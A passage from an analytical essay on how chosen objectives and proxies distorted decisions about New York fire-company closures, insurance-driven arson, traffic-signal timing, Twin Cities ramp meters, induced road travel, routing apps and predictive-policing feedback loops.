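The Wallaces have a harder time explaining why fires fell after 1976. By 1978 both the city and the Bronx had fewer building fires than in 1969, even though the department had not restored the closed companies. This does not refute the Wallaces, because a contagion of fires can end when it runs short of buildings, but they have to assume that this happened.

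Fire deaths do not track the closures closely. They peaked in 1970, when the department also had the most firefighters. The Wallaces projected 340 deaths for 1976, and the actual number was 289. Wolfe cites a study that found 6.1 deaths per thousand building fires in 1958–1971 and 5.4 in 1972–1978. Fires in empty buildings could explain such a drop, since they rarely kill anyone. However, the rate for occupied buildings alone also fell, from about 7.6 deaths per thousand fires in 1970 to about 6.6 in 1976. Even so, falling death rates do not show that the department was saving homes, because people can escape from a building that then burns to a shell.

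### What a longer trip could do

The best available figure for the direct effect of distance is still from RAND's 1977 study, which reported that the share of fires that were serious on arrival rose "about 5 percent" per extra mile. It matters whether this means 5 percent of the share, which would take a 5% share to 5.25%, or 5 percentage points, which would take it to 10%.

The first meaning is more likely. RAND's summary also describes the share already serious at dispatch as "10 percent smaller" for telephone alarms than for alarm boxes. That share was at most 7%, so it could not be 10 percentage points smaller. RAND must mean a relative difference there, and presumably a sentence or two later as well. This does not quite prove it, so both meanings are worth working out.

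In the busy region from the earlier example, eight of the 16 engine companies are out on average. If the region loses two companies, the square-root law puts the average trip at 0.45 miles instead of 0.39, and the extra 0.06 miles takes about six seconds. Suppose the same delay applied across the whole Bronx in 1976, when there were about 14,000 building fires, and that 5% of them, or 700, would have been serious without it. For comparison, the table also gives an extreme case in which every first company has to travel half a mile further.

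| Extra distance | Extra serious fires a year, if 5 percent is relative | Extra serious fires a year, if it means percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 miles | 2 | 42 |
| 0.5 miles | 18 | 350 |

The Bronx had roughly 3,000 more building fires in 1976 than in 1969. Even 350 extra serious fires would have been terrible for the people in them, but a longer trip to a fire makes it bigger and does not by itself cause more fires. Any explanation that blames the closures for the number of fires must therefore include the contagion, or something like it.

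The estimate also covers only the first company to arrive. When the department closed a second section, another crew often remained in the same firehouse, so the first engine may have come from as close as before while the second and third came from further away. The Wallaces add that getting water onto a fire takes two to ten minutes after a company reaches the alarm box. Six seconds of driving is short compared with this, and a crew that is one person short might lose much more time.

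Averages also understate the effect on the busiest evenings. With 11 of the 16 companies out, losing two lengthens the average trip by 0.14 miles, more than twice as much as with eight out. The Wallaces have these evenings in mind when they write about domino effects, in which one fire grows because crews are tied up at another. Longer fires then keep crews out longer, which makes the shortage worse.

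Dispatchers were also sending fewer companies to many alarms. New alarm boxes let callers speak to a dispatcher, and if nobody spoke, the department sent one engine or, at peak times under a later policy, nothing. In a trial in the South Bronx, police and a fire marshal answered 196 such silent alarms, and 190 were false. Ignoring them all would have avoided 190 wasted trips but missed six calls that may have been real. RAND's distance figure does not account for fires to which no one responded.

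The effect of contagion is harder to estimate, but simple arithmetic shows how strong contagion would have to be to have a large effect. Suppose that each serious fire leads, through abandonment and spread, to an average of *r* further serious fires. The total from one fire, including the first, is then 1 + *r* + *r*² and so on, or 1/(1 − *r*). That is about 1.4 fires if *r* is 0.3 and ten if *r* is 0.9.

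If the closures made every fire 6% more likely to become serious (42 extra fires on top of 700), the number of original serious fires and *r* would both rise by 6%. The final total would then rise by about 9% if *r* was 0.3, and more than double if *r* was 0.9. But if RAND's figure is relative, which is the more likely reading, the total would rise by only about 3% even with *r* at 0.9.

So the Wallaces could be right that small cuts did enormous damage, but only if each serious fire in these neighbourhoods was already leading to nearly one more on average, and probably only if the cuts did more harm than the distance figures indicate. *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* describes the contagion but doesn't quantify it. Maps of spreading fires would look much the same whether *r* was 0.5 or 0.9, and would also look similar if a common cause, such as falling rents, were moving from block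 to block.

### Landlords and insurance

In *Born in Flames* (2025), the historian Bench Ansfield argues instead that landlords set the most destructive fires to collect insurance, according to a summary by Ansfield's employer, Temple University (2025). The money came from FAIR (Fair Access to Insurance Requirements) plans, which Congress authorised in 1968 because insurers were refusing to cover poor city neighbourhoods. Insurers had to take part and shared the losses, so none had much reason to check applicants carefully. The plans could not reject a building because of its surroundings, and many paid replacement cost less depreciation, which in a declining area could be far more than the building would sell for.

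In one of Ansfield's cases, the landlord Carmine Lanni bought a Bronx building for $5,000. The New Republic's *Who Burned the Bronx?* reports that it was insured for $250,000. In the summer of 1976, Lanni hired a handyman to burn it, according to Metropolitics' *The Burning of the Bronx*. New York's plan had lost $68.5 million by 1977, according to Dissent's *The Bronx Still Burns*.

The evidence against landlords, which Ansfield calls "unequivocal", is good evidence that landlord arson was real and that the incentive was enormous, but cases like Lanni's cannot show what share of the fires landlords set. The official numbers also leave that share uncertain. Wolfe reports that fire marshals confirmed 3,600 to 4,600 cases of arson a year from 1972 to 1977, or about 7% to 9% of building fires. Francis Cruthers, a fire chief, estimated that the share would have been 25% to 40% if marshals had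 investigated every fire. Some of those arsonists were tenants, vandals or thieves, so landlords probably set a minority of the fires, though they could still have set most of those that destroyed whole buildings.

Ellen, Hartley and colleagues (2025), in *The Bronx Is Burning*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, measured the effect of FAIR plans without having to determine who set each fire. They had no usable records of who held FAIR policies, so they used city directories from 1940 and 1967 for 26 cities to find neighbourhoods where insurers' offices had thinned out. Owners there would have been the most likely to need a FAIR plan. They then combined three comparisons: before and after 1968, between neighbourhoods that had and had not lost insurers, and between states that did and did not adopt the plans by 1970. The last comparison helps separate the plans'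 effect from decline that would have happened anyway, because neighbourhoods that insurers left should then have declined in both groups of states.

The closures did not cause the fires. In the states with plans, neighbourhoods that had lost insurers lost about 313 more pre-war homes per census tract than the comparison predicts, or 30% of the average number in 1950. The losses were in rental and apartment buildings, with little effect on owner-occupied homes, as expected if landlords were responding to the payouts. Ellen and colleagues found no such effect when they repeated the analysis with law firms in place of insurers. The effect for insurers remained when they dropped any one city, so New York and its closures cannot explain the whole result.

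One reason for caution is that only about 4% of the tracts had lost insurers and were in states without plans, so the key comparison rests on perhaps 240 tracts. Another is that about a third of the effect had appeared by the 1970 census, which is very fast for a programme that began in 1968. Many of the states with plans had run similar schemes earlier in the 1960s, which may explain the speed, but so might some other difference between the states.

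Ellen and colleagues also compared fires in 43 cities between 1942 and 1988. Cities in states with plans had 32% more building fires after 1968 than their earlier trends would suggest. They estimate that this meant 13,000 extra fires in New York in 1978, though applying the same percentage to the department's count for that year gives about 11,000. The 32% figure is very uncertain, with a range of about 4% to 68% based on the standard error. It is also an average across cities, so it is only a guess at the effect in New York.

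Even so, this evidence is better than any produced for the closures as a cause of the fires. It has a comparison group, and the central estimate is large enough to account for the whole rise in New York's building fires after 1969. The evidence does not account for the doubling of alarms before 1968.

### Changing one thing at a time

If the department had kept the same budget but aimed for the lowest average travel time over all fires, officials would have closed companies mainly in quiet areas, and Harlem and central Brooklyn would probably have kept most of theirs. Based on the distance figures, this would have prevented between a handful and a few dozen serious fires a year in an area like the Bronx. A goal of reducing damage might have helped more, because it would have given officials a reason to consider crew sizes and the engines that arrived third. Neither goal seems likely to have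 prevented the wave of fires.

Later closures also provide some evidence that closing companies in busy areas does not start an epidemic of fires without other causes. Mayor Michael Bloomberg closed six companies in 2003, and in 2011 the department listed 20 more for closure, relying on simple averages of response times and workloads. Thomson finds that at least 20 of the 26 were in areas with the greatest need, so the bias toward cutting companies in such areas does not depend on RAND's models. Yet the number of fires in the city stayed fairly stable over the two decades to about 2010. This evidence is limited, because six closures are not many and the Bronx was in much better shape in 2003 than in 1975.

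Giving residents a say would have had a limited effect. According to the Wallaces, many local minority politicians, including the Manhattan borough president, Percy Sutton, supported the cuts after officials told them that the new alarm boxes would make up for the lost fire companies. These politicians represented residents but had no independent estimate of what the cuts would do. With one, they might have objected, and the city might have closed companies elsewhere, but the mayor would still have needed the savings.

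How much modelling contagion would have changed the decisions depends on *r*. If *r* was 0.9, preventing one serious fire in the South Bronx would have prevented ten in total, and it would have been worth keeping companies there even if quiet areas had very long waits. If *r* was 0.3, the ranking of areas would have shifted only a little. The Wallaces say that RAND's staff knew by 1969 that fires were spreading in a contagious pattern. If so, leaving contagion out of the models was a serious omission, and somebody should have tried to measure the feedback, even if it proved to be weak.

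Ellen and colleagues' results imply that, without the over-insurance, New York would have had thousands fewer fires a year with or without the closures. The over-insurance and the closures may also have worsened each other's effects. A landlord who burns a building for the money gains from a slow response, and every extra arson kept crews away from other fires. Ellen and colleagues cannot detect this because they leave fire companies out of their comparisons. A 1977 federal survey that tabulated New York's FAIR policies by neighbourhood would allow a rough test of whether, among neighbourhoods with many policies, those that lost a fire company later lost more homes than those that kept theirs.

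## Traffic signals and ramp meters: whose delay is counted, 1958–2001

In New York, officials had to decide whether each fire or each neighbourhood should count equally. Traffic engineers face a similar choice whenever they time a signal, because giving one street a green light makes traffic on another wait. Since the late 1950s, most have tried to minimise total vehicle delay. It is usually hard to measure who loses as a result, but Minneapolis–St Paul is an exception. In 2000 the Minnesota legislature made the state switch off about 430 freeway ramp signals there and measure the effects.

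### Timing a signal

In 1958 F. V. Webster, of Britain's Road Research Laboratory, published a formula for the average delay to a vehicle at a signal with fixed timings. A common simplified version is:

*d* = 0.9 × [ *c*(1 − *g*)² / (2(1 − *gx*)) + *x*² / (2*q*(1 − *x*)) ]

Here *c* is the cycle, the time in seconds the signal takes to go through all its greens once; *g* is the share of the cycle that is green for the street; *q* is the number of vehicles arriving per second; and *x* is the traffic as a share of the most the green time can let through. The first term is the delay there would be if vehicles arrived at even intervals. The second adds the delay from random bunching, and it grows without limit as *x* approaches 1. The 0.9 stands in for a correction that Webster fitted to simulations.

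Webster also derived a rule for the cycle that roughly minimises total delay:

*c* = (1.5*L* + 5) / (1 − *Y*)

*L* is the number of seconds in each cycle when nobody is moving because one stream is stopping and another is starting. *Y* is the sum of each street's traffic as a fraction of what that street could carry if its light were always green. The streets share the green time in proportion to those fractions.

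Suppose two one-way streets cross. Each has 600 vehicles an hour and could carry 1,800 on a permanent green, so *Y* is two-thirds. If *L* is 10 seconds, the best cycle is 60 seconds, each street gets 25 seconds of green, and the average vehicle waits about 22 seconds. If traffic grows by a quarter, the best cycle doubles to 120 seconds and the average wait rises to about 47 seconds.

A formula for one signal cannot show whether the cars it releases will meet a red at the next. In 1969 Dennis Robertson, at the same laboratory, described a program called TRANSYT that simulates groups of vehicles moving through a network and adjusts the timings by trial and error. Its objective is a weighted sum over every stretch of road:

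minimise the sum of (*w* × delay + *k* × stops)

The engineer chooses the weights. If a stop counts as 20 seconds of delay, for example, the program will delay a car by 15 seconds to spare it one stop. TRANSYT produces fixed plans in advance. SCOOT, which the laboratory developed in the 1970s, optimizes much the same objective in real time. It uses detectors upstream of each signal and changes the timings by a few seconds at a time.

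Sydney's SCATS, from the same decade, measures how fully traffic uses each green and divides the time so that competing streets use their greens about equally fully, rather than minimising an index of this kind. It aims for few stops when roads are quiet, low delay when they are moderately busy, and as many vehicles through as possible when they are crowded. Webster's way of sharing the green also equalises use, and Webster meant it as a shortcut to the lowest total delay, so the choice between equality and the lowest total matters less here than in New York's preference for equal response times.

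### A bus, five cars and some pedestrians

Vehicle delay is a poor proxy for people's delay when some vehicles are much fuller than others. Suppose a bus carrying 40 people is waiting on a side street, five cars with one person each are waiting on the main road, and whoever goes second waits 20 seconds longer. Holding the cars adds 100 vehicle-seconds of delay and holding the bus adds only 20, so a controller that counts vehicles holds the bus, even though this adds 800 person-seconds of delay instead of 100. Engineers can correct this by counting the bus as more than five cars, and later versions of SCOOT can hold a green for an approaching bus, but someone has to decide to use these options.

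Ten pedestrians at the kerb add nothing to either total. Engineers usually include pedestrians as a constraint, by requiring enough time to cross safely. This constraint does not limit how long pedestrians wait for the walk signal. At the crossing in the earlier example, with a 10-second walk signal in each cycle, the average pedestrian waits 21 seconds when the cycle is 60 seconds and 50 seconds when it is 120.

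At the higher level of traffic, a 90-second cycle would cut pedestrians' average wait to 36 seconds and add about five seconds to each vehicle's. If every vehicle carries one person, the shorter cycle causes less total delay once about 500 pedestrians cross per hour. Webster's rule gives 120 seconds regardless of how many people cross, because it omits pedestrian delay. Anyone who trains a signal controller to learn its own timings also has to decide whose delay to count.

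### The ramp meters of Minneapolis–St Paul

A ramp meter is a signal on a freeway entrance that lets vehicles in one or two at a time. A freeway carries less traffic once it jams, so holding some vehicles back can let more through in total. In *Ramp metering and freeway bottleneck capacity*, Zhang and Levinson studied 27 bottlenecks in the Twin Cities for seven weeks with meters and seven without. The meters raised capacity by postponing congestion and sometimes preventing it.

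The Minnesota Department of Transportation, or Mn/DOT, first tested ramp meters in 1969 and added most of them in the 1990s. Michalopoulos, Hourdos and Xin (2005), in *Evaluation and Improvement of the Stratified Ramp Metering Algorithm Through Microscopic Simulation*, describe the rule that ran them until 2000, called ZONE. It divided each freeway into stretches ending at a bottleneck and tried to keep the traffic entering a stretch equal to the traffic leaving it:

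metered entries = bottleneck capacity + exits + spare room − traffic from upstream − unmetered entries

Suppose a bottleneck can pass 6,000 vehicles an hour. Each hour, 4,800 vehicles arrive from upstream, 200 enter from unmetered ramps and 800 leave at exits, and there is no spare room on the freeway. The meters can then admit 1,800 an hour, or 300 at each of six ramps. If 350 an hour arrive at each ramp, the freeway keeps moving, but after an hour each ramp has a queue of 50 vehicles and a driver who joins it waits ten minutes. The equation does not include the length of the queue.

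The transport researcher David Levinson reports in *Metering Motoring*, published on Streets.mn, that waits at some ramps exceeded 20 minutes by the late 1990s. In 1999 Dick Day, a state senator, proposed shutting off all the meters. Mn/DOT's chief ramp meter engineer told the Minneapolis *Star Tribune* that drivers with no faster route were people "I would encourage to change jobs or change houses". According to Levinson, the engineers did not consider ramp delay an important measure. They reasoned that if more vehicles were using the freeway at higher speeds, total delay must be falling. They also expected a shutdown to be catastrophic.

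Mn/DOT commissioned three studies from the University of Minnesota, but none involved turning off the ramp meters. In May 2000 the legislature insisted on a test with the meters off. The university's researchers and many of Mn/DOT's own ramp meter engineers were excluded from it, so Levinson's account of the politics comes from someone close to one of the excluded groups.

### Eight weeks without meters

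Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001) is the official report on the test, which cost $651,600. The consultants first collected data from 11 September to 15 October 2000, while the meters were on. Mn/DOT then turned off every meter until 8 December, and the consultants waited a week for drivers to adjust before collecting data again. Cameras, message signs and crews for clearing incidents kept working throughout. The consultants took detailed measurements on several parallel streets and on four freeways, covering eight combinations of freeway direction and rush hour. They also surveyed 1,500 travellers by telephone, half before the shut-off and half during it.

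| Rush-hour average | Meters on | Meters off | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles on the freeway | 14,442 | 13,168 | −9% |
| Freeway speed (mph) | 53.5 | 46.1 | −14% |
| Time to drive about nine miles (minutes) | 10.8 | 13.2 | +22% |
| Typical variation in that time (minutes) | 2.1 | 4.0 | +91% |
| Time on the ramp (minutes) | 2.6 | 0.3 | −2.31 minutes |
| Crashes on all metered freeways | 377 expected | 476 | +26% |

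The consultants reported that travel-time reliability fell by 91%, meaning that the spare time a driver had to allow rose from about two minutes to four.

The 26% increase in crashes is adjusted for the season. Crashes rose from 261 with the meters on to 476 with them off, but in 1998 and 1999 they had risen by about 44% between the same two periods, as the days shortened and the weather worsened. That seasonal rise would have taken 261 to 377, and 476 is 26% more than that. With counts this small, chance alone gives the increase a range of roughly 4% to 53%, so its direction is more certain than its size. Side-swipes tripled, as expected when vehicles merge in bunches, and eight evaluations elsewhere found that meters cut crashes by 32% on average.

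The saving in travel time was small. Cambridge Systematics calculated that on an average route, metering saved 590 hours on the freeway in each rush hour period and added 516 hours on the ramps, a net saving of 74 hours. Repeating this calculation for each of the eight cases shows that metering saved time in four and lost time in four. It saved about 600 hours per morning on I-35E southbound and lost about 240 on I-35W northbound. In the four cases where metering lost time, the engineers' inference was wrong, and freeway flow failed as a proxy for total delay because the freeway ran faster while drivers as a group spent longer getting through.

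The consultants estimated that metering saved 25,121 hours of travel time a year across the whole region, worth about $250,000, less than a tenth of the $2.6 million annual cost of running and replacing the meters. Nearly all of the $40 million in annual benefits came from other effects. Avoiding unexpected delay was valued at $25.4 million, and avoiding 1,041 crashes at $18.2 million.

The estimate that metering saved the region 2.6 million hours of unexpected delay a year is doubtful. Metering reduced the variation in freeway times by 1.9 minutes but increased the variation in ramp times by 1.85 minutes. By the method the consultants used for travel time, the gain on an average route falls from about 457 hours to about 43 when ramps are included, which is hard to reconcile with the regional total. That total may leave out the ramps. *Travel Time Variability After A Shock* (Zhang and Levinson,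 2001) valued the gain from steadier trips at about 37% of the gain from shorter ones. In the official figures, the gain from steadier trips is about a hundred times the gain from shorter ones.

Excluding unexpected delay leaves a benefit of about $14.6 million a year, still more than five times the cost of the meters and nearly twice the cost of the region's entire congestion management system. The case for metering then rests mostly on preventing crashes. It may be somewhat stronger, because the consultants' follow-up report puts the extra fuel that metering used at 22,246 gallons a year instead of 5.5 million, which would remove a cost of almost $8 million. The same report puts the rise in crashes without metering at 24%.

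### Who waited and who gained

The average driver at a ramp meter waited 2.31 minutes and then saved 2.45 minutes over nine miles of freeway. At that rate, a trip had to cover about eight and a half miles of freeway to make up for the wait, though the distance varied a great deal between roads. In *Ramp Meters on Trial*, Levinson, Zhang and colleagues (2002) found that on Route 169, trips of more than three exits gained from metering and shorter trips lost. In a later version with the same title, which covered more freeways, Levinson and Zhang (2006) concluded that metering generally helped freeway traffic but might not shorten whole trips once ramp delay was included.

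Many drivers benefited from the meters without waiting at them. Only 54% of rush-hour travellers on the tested routes regularly met a working meter. The rest used carpool lanes that bypassed the queue, met meters that were not operating, or joined the freeway beyond the metered area. People who lived far out therefore got faster trips partly at the expense of people who lived closer in. Senator Day represented a town outside the metered area, so any constituents who commuted to the cities probably benefited too.

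Travellers' opinions followed this pattern. During the shut-off, those with the longest trips and those who lived furthest from the centre were the most likely to report that traffic had got worse, and the least keen to leave the meters off. Drivers on I-35W thought their trips had become shorter, which fits the measurements. Among users of the tested routes, support for changing the system rose from about 60% to 70%, while support for restoring the original system fell from 20% to 10%. About 20% wanted the meters off for good, before and during the test.

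The experiment showed that the region was better off with the old meters than with none, mainly because there were fewer crashes. The complaint about the ramps was also sound, because the waits were long, often took more time than they saved, and fell on particular people. The engineers knew about the queues and had decided that they didn't matter much, so better information would not have fixed the long waits. How much one driver should wait to speed up another's trip was a disputed objective, and the legislature took that decision away from the engineers.

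Since every meter was either on or off, the experiment could not show which metering rule was best. Eight weeks was also too short for people to change where they lived or worked.

### A limit on waiting

Mn/DOT turned the meters back on in December 2000, but it left some off, ran the rest for only four hours a day and let vehicles through faster. Cambridge Systematics' *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002) reports that by September 2001 there were no queues at the ramps in the study area, but freeways were 5% to 10% slower and carried 5% less traffic than in autumn 2000 with full metering. The field measurements ran from 10 to 28 September 2001, so the aftermath of the 11 September attacks may have affected them. The crash comparison avoids this problem because it used January to July 2001, when crashes were 15% higher than the average for 1998–2000.

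Drivers still preferred the lighter metering. Their average satisfaction with the meters rose from 5.0 out of 10 before the shut-off to 6.1, and support for removing them completely fell from 21% to 14%.

The permanent replacement, which Mn/DOT began to introduce in March 2002, kept the aim of moving as much freeway traffic as possible but added the constraints that nobody should wait more than four minutes at an ordinary ramp or two minutes at a ramp between freeways, and that queues should not reach the surrounding streets. Mn/DOT (2009) describes the four-minute limit as a requirement of state law.

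Every 30 seconds, the program estimates the number of vehicles *N* queuing at each ramp and calculates the slowest rate at which it may release them:

minimum release rate = *N* / maximum wait

If a ramp needs a faster rate than its share of the freeway's free space, the program slows other ramps nearby, as far as their own limits allow. In the earlier example, each queue reaches 20 vehicles after 24 minutes. Clearing 20 vehicles in four minutes requires a rate of 300 an hour, the meter's existing rate. As the queue grows past 23, the minimum rises to 350, the rate at which vehicles arrive. From then on, 2,100 vehicles an hour enter a stretch with room for 1,800, and the freeway starts to jam.

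Michalopoulos and colleagues simulated the new rule on two freeways, using traffic from three afternoons on each. It cut total ramp delay by 63% to 81% compared with ZONE. On the worst ramp on Route 169, the longest wait on one afternoon fell from 22 minutes to less than one. The limit on waits did not always hold, because the program can only estimate the queue. At another ramp that afternoon, one driver waited 7.6 minutes.

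Total delay on the ramps and freeway combined rose by 31% to 133%. Compared with no metering, the new rule reduced freeway delay by up to 14% but increased total travel time by 0.5% to 7.5% on all six afternoons. Its main advantage over no metering is therefore probably safety. The simulation did not measure safety directly, but vehicles on the freeway made fewer stops on all six afternoons.

The percentages also imply that each hour of waiting the new rule removed from the ramps added between 1.6 and 3.8 hours of delay on the freeway, depending on the afternoon, so total vehicle delay rose. But Cambridge Systematics noted that travellers typically perceive a wait as about twice as long as it is. If a minute at a red light on a ramp is twice as unpleasant as a minute of slow driving, the limit was worth having on three of the six afternoons, before counting any extra crashes.

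## How drivers respond: new roads, routing apps and traffic data

Webster's formula and TRANSYT both treat the amount of traffic as fixed, but over several years drivers respond to changes in the roads. A faster road attracts trips that people would otherwise have made at another time, by another route or not at all, and some of the delay returns. A model that holds demand fixed omits this feedback, as it would omit the claimed contagion of fires in New York. The feedback can make an objective fail even if it would be correct for a fixed number of trips.

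### New lanes and new traffic

Planners call the extra driving that new roads cause "induced travel". The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) explains that the basic planning model takes the number of trips between each origin and destination as fixed and predicts only which routes drivers will take. A version with "elastic demand" also lets the number of trips change, but is harder to calibrate.

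Measuring induced travel is difficult because governments don't build roads at random. If they build where traffic is about to grow, the roads will seem to cause traffic that was coming anyway. If they build to revive declining cities, the effect will look too small. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, addressed this problem with data on 228 US metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. Among cities with similar populations and geography, they found that those with 10% more interstate lanes had 8.6% more interstate traffic. When they compared each city with itself ten years earlier, 10% more lanes came with 10.0% more traffic.

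For their preferred estimate, they used only the part of each city's network that they could predict from three old maps: explorers' routes from 1835 to 1850, railways in 1898 and a 1947 plan for the interstates. These maps predate recent traffic, so this part of the network is unlikely to be a response to it. They estimated that traffic grows by 10.3% when lanes grow by 10%, with a range of about 8% to 12.5% based on the standard error. If lanes and traffic both grow by 10%, each lane is as full as before and drivers save no time.

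Duranton and Turner attribute 19% to 29% of the extra traffic to trucks, 9% to 39% to residents driving more, 5% to 21% to people moving to the city, and at most 10% to drivers switching from other roads. Only the top ends of these ranges add up to the whole increase, so each source's share is less certain than the total. New lanes caused only a small part of the period's growth in traffic, since interstate lanes in the average city grew by 12% over the twenty years while traffic on them doubled.

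A signal plan that gets more vehicles through a junction should attract traffic in the same way, although this study did not test that. Induced travel can defeat the goal of reducing delay, but the road is still useful because the extra trips benefit the people who make them.

*Congestion in Highways When Tolls and Railroads Matter* (Garcia-López, Pasidis and Viladecans-Marsal, 2020) confirmed the main result for 545 European cities between 1985 and 2005. It found that induced traffic was considerably smaller in cities that charged for road use, and that congestion fell as public transport expanded. Duranton and Turner had found no effect of public transport on traffic, but they mostly measured buses, while the European study measured railways and subways.

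Dutch evidence is harder to reconcile with the idea that added traffic cancels the whole benefit of new lanes. Ossokina, van Ommeren and van Mourik (2023), in *Do highway widenings reduce congestion?*, used detectors in the road surface to follow traffic for six years after widenings. Traffic rose strongly, yet trips still became substantially faster, and the benefits in those six years covered 40% of the construction cost. Added traffic could still cancel the whole benefit if new lanes take longer than six years to fill, or if the extra cars slow other roads in the region.

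At a 2023 expert panel in southern California, the academics mostly accepted that traffic grows in proportion to lanes, while the practitioners mostly doubted it. Manville (2024), who ran the panel, sides with the academics in *Induced Travel Estimation Revisited*. Older studies found smaller effects, but they either did not account for how governments choose where to build or counted traffic only on the new road. Manville concedes that widening an old road might induce less traffic than building a new one. Proportional growth therefore seems the best single estimate for a whole region over a decade or more, but a less reliable one for the first few years after a particular widening.

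### Grading roads by delay

For decades American engineers have graded how well a road or junction works by its "level of service", from A for free-flowing traffic to F for a jam. The grade became the most common measure of a project's traffic impact under California's environmental review law, although no state legislation required its use, according to the *Guide to SB 743* (2021) from ITE, the professional body for transport engineers. A new building that slowed cars therefore counted as harming the environment, and a standard remedy was to widen the road or enlarge the junction. The Governor's Office of Planning and Research warned that such remedies could increase driving and emissions and discourage other ways of getting around.

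The grade also depended on where the new traffic went. Suppose 200 flats in a city centre add 50 cars an hour to a junction that is close to grade E, enough to drop it to that grade. The same flats at the edge of the region might cause three times as much driving but still pass the test that the central flats fail, because the traffic is spread over 30 junctions and none of them drops a grade. Streetsblog California's *The Next Step in Getting Rid of Level of Service* (2015) reproduces the state's own illustration of this problem.

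Low delay at nearby junctions was thus a poor proxy for low environmental harm, and adding road space to fix a bad grade reinforced the loop. Caltrans, the state's transport department, accepts that the old measure led to more road capacity and more driving. A 2013 law, Senate Bill 743, ended its use in environmental review, and the state replaced it with vehicle miles travelled, the total distance that a project causes people to drive. Many agencies treat 1 July 2020 as the official start of the new measure. The *Fremont SB743 Factsheet* (2022), from ABAG, the Bay Area's association of local governments, notes that cities can still use level of service when they review site access and local traffic.

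Caltrans now estimates the travel induced by highway expansions with a calculator based on the assumption that 10% more lanes bring 10% more driving on interstates and 7.5% more on other major highways. For interstates, this implies that each new lane will be as busy as the region's average lane. In Manville's example, 20 new lane-miles around Riverside and San Bernardino add about 101 million vehicle miles a year, or roughly 13,800 vehicles a day in each lane. Caltrans acknowledges that regions will differ from the average and says it needs more research on particular places and types of project.

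Vehicle miles are also a proxy. Manville invokes Goodhart's law and points out that driving can fall for bad reasons, such as a recession, and rise for good ones, such as a poor family getting its first car. Two new freeway lanes blocked by boulders would score better on the state's measure than two new lanes with tolls, because the blocked lanes would add no driving. Agencies can also offset a road's extra miles by paying for light rail or affordable housing, but little evidence shows that light rail reduces driving, and market-rate housing near transit probably reduces it more than affordable housing does. The UC Davis Institute of Transportation Studies' *Let's be Honest About Highway Expansions* observes that the only way to offset an expansion fully is not to build it. Manville still considers vehicle miles almost certainly better than level of service for judging many development projects,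 but would prefer to charge drivers directly for congestion and pollution.

### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can slow everyone down even if the number of trips stays the same. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city each morning by one of two routes. The northern route starts on a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and continues on a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. The drivers split evenly, so each narrow road carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, and every trip takes 65 minutes.

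The city then opens a link between the midpoints of the two routes, which takes no time to cross. A driver can now take the northern narrow road, the link and the southern narrow road. The first to try it arrives in 40 minutes, and others follow. Once all 4,000 drivers take this route, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the trip takes 80. Either old route would now take 85 minutes, with 40 on a narrow road and 45 on a wide one, so no driver gains by switching alone. Everyone would save 15 minutes if the city closed the link.

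The result depends on how busy the roads are. With fewer than 3,000 drivers, the link would shorten everyone's trip. Duranton and Turner set such cases aside as "pathological", and most new roads add capacity. The example still matters for control because every driver in it is well informed and chooses the best route for themselves.

### Routing apps

A routing app such as Google Maps or Waze only gives advice, but if enough drivers follow it, that advice largely determines how traffic spreads across a city, and the app becomes a controller. Its objective is usually to minimize the travel time of the driver who requested the route.

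Suppose the link in Braess's example is a little-known residential street, and an app gradually shows it to more of the 4,000 drivers. Those who do not know about it keep splitting evenly between the old routes.

| Drivers who know about the link | Their trip (minutes) | Everyone else's trip (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
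| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

The app's advice is correct for each user in every row. The average trip is shortest when 500 drivers use the link, but the other 3,500 would then wait longer so that the 500 could save 20 minutes. To minimise total delay, the app would have to choose the 500 and hide the shortcut from everyone else. Alternatively, the city could charge a toll that drivers disliked as much as 22.5 minutes of travel. The table leaves out the people who live on the link, who face more noise and danger with every car. The app's objective omits them too, and would still do so if it minimised drivers' total delay.

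Simulations of real roads show the same shift onto local streets. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility* (2017) modelled the I-210 freeway near Los Angeles and the main streets beside it. Without apps, most drivers stayed on the slow freeway, although the streets were faster. As more drivers used apps, travel times on the freeway and the streets converged. This helps drivers stuck on the freeway but slows those who were already using the streets.

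Frequent updates can cause another problem, similar to the one the 250 towns had when they all bought electricity using the previous day's prices. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, proved that in their model, drivers with live information can keep switching between highways, so that congestion swings from one to the other. They propose limiting how quickly drivers react. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) describes another model, in which live advice can reduce the flow through a network so much that some traffic gets stuck at the entrance.

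Some evidence also supports the app makers. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) cites a Google simulation of Salt Lake City in which the company's routing cut average travel time by 6.5% and carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7%. The paper's own simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome found that navigation services reduced emissions when traffic was light. These results are compatible with the models of harm, since an app can save people a lot of time by steering them around a crash and still send too many of them down one shortcut in the same network. But all these results come from simulations, and a citywide average can improve while a few streets get much worse.

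Some cities have responded by restricting their streets. Fremont, California, banned certain rush-hour turns into residential areas. In January 2018 Leonia, a New Jersey town near the George Washington Bridge, closed about 60 streets to non-residents at rush hour, but a judge struck the ban down that August. Waze has maintained that public roads are open to all drivers and that it will follow any legal restriction. It is reasonable to leave the city to decide how much traffic a street should take. However, a city can usually only close a street or leave it open, while an app could limit how many drivers it sends there.

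### Learning only from where you look

A controller can also go wrong when nobody changes their behaviour, if its data come only from the places it selected for observation. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses software that uses records of past incidents to decide where to send police patrols. The same reasoning applies to a city that sends building or sewer inspectors wherever earlier inspections found the most faults.

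The model is an urn of coloured balls, red for area A and black for area B. Each day the city draws a ball at random, sends its one officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds an incident, the city adds another ball of that colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the city's estimate of A's share of incidents and the chance that the officer goes to A.

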